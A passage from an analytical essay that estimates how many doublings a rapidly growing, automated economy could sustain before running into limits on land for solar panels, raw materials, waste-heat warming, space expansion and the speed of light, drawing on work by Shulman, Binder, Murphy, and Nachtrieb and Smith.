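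China's rush to beat the new rules shows that installation can go much faster. Developers completed 111 gigawatts in May 2025, according to PV Tech. A full year at that pace would add about 1,330 gigawatts, twice what the world installed in 2025. Many of these projects must have been under construction for months, so May's figure overstates what developers could sustain. It is still good evidence that prices and regulations, not physical limits, set the pace of installation in 2025.

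Manufacturing could be a bigger obstacle for countries that wanted to expand on their own. The IEA forecasts that China will still have more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity in 2030 (PV Tech, *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*). Joule Post reports that US panel prices rose by 35% in the three months before new import measures were due to take effect in December 2026. A country cut off from Chinese suppliers would have to build panel factories before it could double its solar capacity every year.

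In a fully automated economy, demand for electricity would grow with the economy, so finding buyers would be less of a problem. Starting from an average output of 0.32 terawatts, solar power would need about six doublings to supply 20 terawatts, roughly the world's current energy use. That would take six years if solar output doubled every year, or about 25 years at the growth rate that SolarPower Europe forecasts to 2030.

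## How many doublings sunlight and waste heat allow

If solar power supplied the 20 terawatts that the world uses now, it could double only about eight more times before panels covered all the land on Earth. Nuclear and fossil power would reach a limit after a similar number of doublings, because nearly all the energy they release turns into heat, which would warm the planet dangerously. An economy that doubled every year without using less energy per unit of output would therefore reach these limits within about a decade.

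### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of about 128 million square kilometres, so it intercepts about 174,000 terawatts, which is 8,700 times as much power as people use.

Panels could turn only a small part of this into electricity. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, including the night side. Clouds, air and the ground reflect about 30% of it into space, and the atmosphere absorbs some of the rest. A sunny site on the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and Binder's plastic film would convert 40 of those watts into electricity. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land with the film would therefore generate about 6,000 terawatts. This estimate is somewhat high because much of the land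 is cloudy or close to the poles.

| Source of energy | Terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on an area the size of the Sahara | 370 | 4.2 |
| Panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.2 |
| Panels on all land and sea | 20,000 | 10.0 |
| All sunlight striking Earth | 174,000 | 13.1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44.1 |

Ten doublings would require covering the oceans as well as the land. People would presumably object much earlier, since they also need land for farms, forests and cities.

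Even large improvements add few doublings. Panels twice as efficient would allow one more, or one extra year for an economy that doubles annually. Covering the oceans would add fewer than two. If an all-electric economy could do today's work with 10 terawatts instead of 20, every count in the table would also rise by one.

### Shulman's energy budget

Shulman makes a more optimistic estimate in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). He starts from about 200,000 terawatts of sunlight and assumes people could harvest 5–10% of it. Shared equally, that would give everyone alive today more than a million watts, compared with about 2,500 now.

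A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines used energy as efficiently as people do, a million watts per person could power 50,000 AI minds or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour around the clock, the work of 50,000 minds would cost about $44 billion a year.

Computers are still far less energy-efficient than brains. Nvidia's H100, which Shulman considers close to a brain in computing power, draws up to 700 watts, so a million watts would run only about 1,400 of them. The dollar figure is also a poor measure of how rich people would be, because nobody would pay today's wages for work that had become so plentiful.

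Harvesting 5–10% of sunlight would be difficult too. Binder's film on all land would deliver only about 3.5%. Shulman envisions better panels, with 40–50% efficiency, and points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, which people hardly use. Plants also leave most sunlight unused, capturing only about 100 terawatts in total, partly because nutrients sink out of reach in most of the ocean and deserts lack water. Floating solar farms would not have those problems, though people might prefer to keep the oceans empty.

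The supply of mental work could grow much more than the supply of energy. Shulman imagines energy becoming a hundred or a thousand times as plentiful while mental work becomes millions of times as plentiful. An hour of a lawyer's time would then be thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. So software, medicine and other products of research could keep improving quickly after physical output stopped growing.

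### Materials for the panels

Binder compares the materials in the lightweight solar system, including its cables and batteries, with the amounts available in the ground. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and resources also include deposits that might become profitable later. The table gives some results in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 100 terawatts | For 1,000 terawatts | For 6,000 terawatts | Reserves | Resources |
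|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine, which the light-absorbing layers need, would run out at 60–70 terawatts, after fewer than two doublings. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium would be harder to obtain, but Binder expects engineers could design absorbing layers without it. Tin reserves would last until about 500 terawatts.

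Copper resources would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, after a little over six doublings. Binder writes that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land. This is true only if undiscovered deposits contain several billion more tonnes, as the estimates cited earlier suggest they do.

In the interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. This seems right for solar power, because engineers could replace most of the scarce elements or get them from poorer sources. But the table covers only the power system. The rest of the economy would run short of copper sooner, after about three doublings, unless it switched to aluminium.

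The table also counts only equipment in use at one time. That equipment lasts one year, so without recycling, an economy that doubled annually would use up about twice these amounts in total and reach each shortage one doubling sooner.

### Heat from nuclear and fossil power

Nuclear fusion could in principle supply far more energy than solar panels on Earth. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium contains more than twenty million times as much energy as all coal, oil, gas and uranium resources combined. This deuterium would last about 34 years even if energy use doubled every year, but the heat would become unbearable much sooner.

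Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Its temperature settles at the point where it loses as much energy as it gains. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to calculate how much waste heat would warm a planet:

Δ*T* / *T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*) × *S*))^(1/4) − 1

Δ*T* is the warming and *T*₀ is the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C) for Earth. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, *S* is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the albedo, the share of sunlight reflected, about 0.3. Earth absorbs an average of (1 − *A*) × *S* / 4, or 238 watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface that is 1% hotter radiates about 4% more.

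Human energy use now releases 20 terawatts of heat, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. After seven doublings, it would release 5.1 watts per square metre, or 2.2% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. To radiate that much more heat, the planet's absolute temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of that percentage, or 1.5 °C.

| Doublings | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
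|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 °C |
| 7 | 5.1 | 1.5 °C |
| 8 | 10 | 3 °C |
| 9 | 20 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 12 | 164 | 40 °C |

Waste heat would add to the warming from greenhouse gases, which Balbi and Lingam estimate at 2.7 watts per square metre so far. Waste heat would match that figure after six doublings.

Balbi and Lingam cite a modelling study in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. They also cite an estimate that warming of 12 °C would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and other mammals. With warming of around 42 °C, the atmosphere would contain so much water vapour that the planet could begin losing its oceans to space. If energy use doubled every year, it would be high enough to cause these amounts of warming after about nine, ten and twelve years respectively.

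The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out changes in the climate that amplify it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. By the usual estimate, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by about 3 °C. The formula gives only 1.2 °C for the same amount of heat. If waste heat had a similar effect to carbon dioxide, seven doublings would bring nearly 4 °C of warming.

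The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but oceans take years to warm. If the economy doubled every year, the temperature would probably lag a year or more behind the values in the table. It would keep rising for some time after energy use stopped growing.

Nachtrieb and Smith call waste heat a hard limit that efficiency cannot bypass. People could raise that limit by blocking some sunlight, but even if they blocked all of it, Earth could radiate only 238 watts per square metre at its present temperature. Waste heat would reach that level after twelve and a half doublings.

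### Why solar power adds less heat

A solar panel mostly uses energy that would have warmed Earth anyway. Bare ground turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat immediately, while the electricity from a panel becomes heat when someone uses it. The panel adds heat mainly because it is darker than the surface it covers, so it absorbs light that the surface would have reflected back into space.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black panel that turned all sunlight into electricity would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it delivered, because Earth reflects 30% of sunlight on average. They call this a lower bound, since a less efficient panel must darken a larger area to deliver the same power.

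Binder's film is a more realistic case. It would deliver a fifth of the light that reaches it as electricity. The table assumes that the film reflects 10% of the light and that a nuclear or coal power station turns a third of its heat into electricity.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Film on ground that reflects 20% of sunlight | 0.5 watts |
| Film on bright desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 watts |
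| Nuclear or coal power station | 3 watts |

By this rough estimate, solar power on ordinary ground adds about a sixth as much heat as a power station, and in a bright desert about two-fifths as much. Over the ocean, which is already dark, it would add almost none.

If the film covered all land, and the land had reflected 20% of sunlight on average, the darkening would add about 6 watts per square metre across the whole planet, which by the formula would cause 1.7 °C of warming. Producing the same 6,000 terawatts of electricity in power stations would release 18,000 terawatts of heat and warm Earth by about 10 °C. The effect of covering so much land is very uncertain, because solar farms can also warm or cool their surroundings in other ways.

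Lack of space would therefore stop solar power from growing after about eight doublings, and waste heat would stop nuclear power after seven to nine. Using both would not help much, since twice as much energy allows only one more doubling.

### The same limit at different growth rates

The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko described this limit in 1969. He wrote that, at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

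Murphy calculates in *Limits to economic growth* that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, as AI's electricity use has recently. In their equations, the time is *k*/*r*, where *r* is the continuous growth rate and *k* is about 10. If energy use doubled every year, *r* would be 0.69 and the time would be roughly 14 years.

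The dates differ so much because the calculations assume different growth rates. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 13.4 doublings to the boiling point, and the other two calculations come within about one doubling of that.

| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Time until 6 °C of warming | Time until Earth's surface reaches 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 270 years | 400 years |
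| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 42 years | 62 years |
| 69% a year (annual doubling) | 1 year | 9 years | 13 years |

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, correctly notes that Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C, and so calls 67 years an upper bound. But that figure also depends on all the world's energy use growing by 15% a year, starting immediately. If only the energy use of data centres grew that fast, data centres would take almost 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does now, and Earth's surface would reach 100 °C after about a century.

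Murphy does not expect any of this to happen, and uses the calculation to show that past growth in energy use cannot continue for many more centuries. Murphy thinks it is likely to end within decades for other reasons, such as dwindling fossil fuels. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would become a problem centuries from now, but in an economy that doubled every year, it would become one within the lifetimes of the people who built the first automated factories.

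### Whether physical limits would come early

Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are unlikely to stop explosive growth early. These counts support that view if explosive growth means 30% a year. With constant energy intensity, an economy growing that fast would need 6,000 terawatts after about 22 years, when its output would be 300 times today's. Even if panels covered only a tenth of the land, growth could continue for 13 years and raise output 30-fold.

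Growth that keeps accelerating has much less room. In the earlier hyperbolic example, the economy must reach about 530 times its present size before it can double in a year. If energy intensity stayed constant, an economy that size would need more than 10,000 terawatts, which is more than Binder's film could deliver from all land.

The example takes more than 60 years to get that far, so falling energy intensity would probably allow another doubling or two. But the economy would still run short of space for panels soon after it began to double every year. Annual doubling could last longer if automation raised the growth rate suddenly, while the economy was still close to its present size. Such a jump, which Binder's calculation describes, would leave room for about eight doublings, minus any that occurred during the transition.

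These limits apply to energy use and, less directly, to physical output. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* argues that heat from energy use also puts an upper limit on GDP, even after carbon emissions reach net zero. That conclusion depends on how far energy use per unit of GDP can fall, the point on which Murphy and Noah Smith disagreed. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* finds that productivity gains at their historical rate could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. It also finds that projections of future productivity are very sensitive to their assumptions.

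### Moving industry into space

An economy could avoid both limits by moving the industries that use the most energy off the planet. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat. That is enough for about 31 more doublings. Computing would be the easiest industry to move because its output is information, which can travel back to Earth by radio or laser.

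SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for its competitor Blue Origin. Sunlight in a suitable orbit is almost constant, and panels there could deliver about 340 watts per square metre at 25% efficiency, more than eight times as much as on the ground. Cooling would take a lot of equipment, however, because heat can escape into a vacuum only as radiation. A radiator at room temperature sheds about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so each terawatt of computing would need about 1,100 square kilometres of radiators.

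Launching everything from Earth would work only on a fairly small scale. Even if panels in orbit were as light as Binder's film, at 100 grams per square metre, each terawatt would need about 290,000 tonnes of them. Rockets carrying 100 tonnes each would have to make nearly 3,000 flights per terawatt, not counting those for chips and radiators. For 20,000 terawatts, that would be almost 60 million flights.

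Growth on that scale would therefore need mines and factories on the Moon or asteroids. In principle there is enough material. A swarm of collectors as light as Binder's film, surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance, would have about two-fifths of the Moon's mass. At 25% efficiency, it would supply enough energy for about 42 doublings from today's level. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed such swarms in 1960, but nobody has built even a small factory that can reproduce itself in space.

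Distance would also slow growth. If new equipment spent a year in transit before anyone could use it, output that would otherwise double every year would double every 19 months, according to the delay formula given earlier. Generating power in space would not allow more industry on Earth, because energy beamed down would still end up as heat there.

Shulman's main concern about expansion into space is political. If robots in space doubled 12 times in a year, a country with a one-year lead would have 4,096 times as many machines as a rival just starting. It could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before the rival caught up technologically, and then keep that advantage indefinitely. The Outer Space Treaty treats space as belonging to everyone, but Shulman doesn't assume it would stop such an expansion. The danger would be much smaller with annual doubling, since a one-year lead would give a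 country only twice as many machines as its rival.

### The speed of light

After 44 annual doublings, an economy would need the Sun's entire output, and a year later it would need twice that. The nearest stars, in the Alpha Centauri system, are more than four light-years away. Even if ships had set out decades earlier to build collectors there, the stars' energy would allow fewer than two more doublings.

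Nachtrieb and Smith show that every constant growth rate eventually meets the same obstacle. If stars are spread evenly through space, the energy available to an expanding civilisation is proportional to the volume it occupies, and so to the cube of its radius. For its energy use to grow at a rate *r*, its radius has to grow at a rate of *r*/3. The edge of a civilisation with radius *X* must therefore move outwards at a speed of *rX*/3, which reaches the speed of light when

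*X* = 3/*r* light-years

With annual doubling, this happens at a radius of 4.3 light-years, about the distance to Alpha Centauri. At 15% growth a year it happens at 20 light-years, and at Murphy's 2.3% at about 130. Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would rise from the Sun's output to that of all the stars in the Milky Way in 1,100 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

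A civilisation could keep expanding after that, but not exponentially. If its edge moved outwards at the speed of light, its energy supply would grow with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate would be about 3 divided by the number of years since the expansion began. After a century, growth would be down to 3% a year, and after a thousand years it would be 0.3%.
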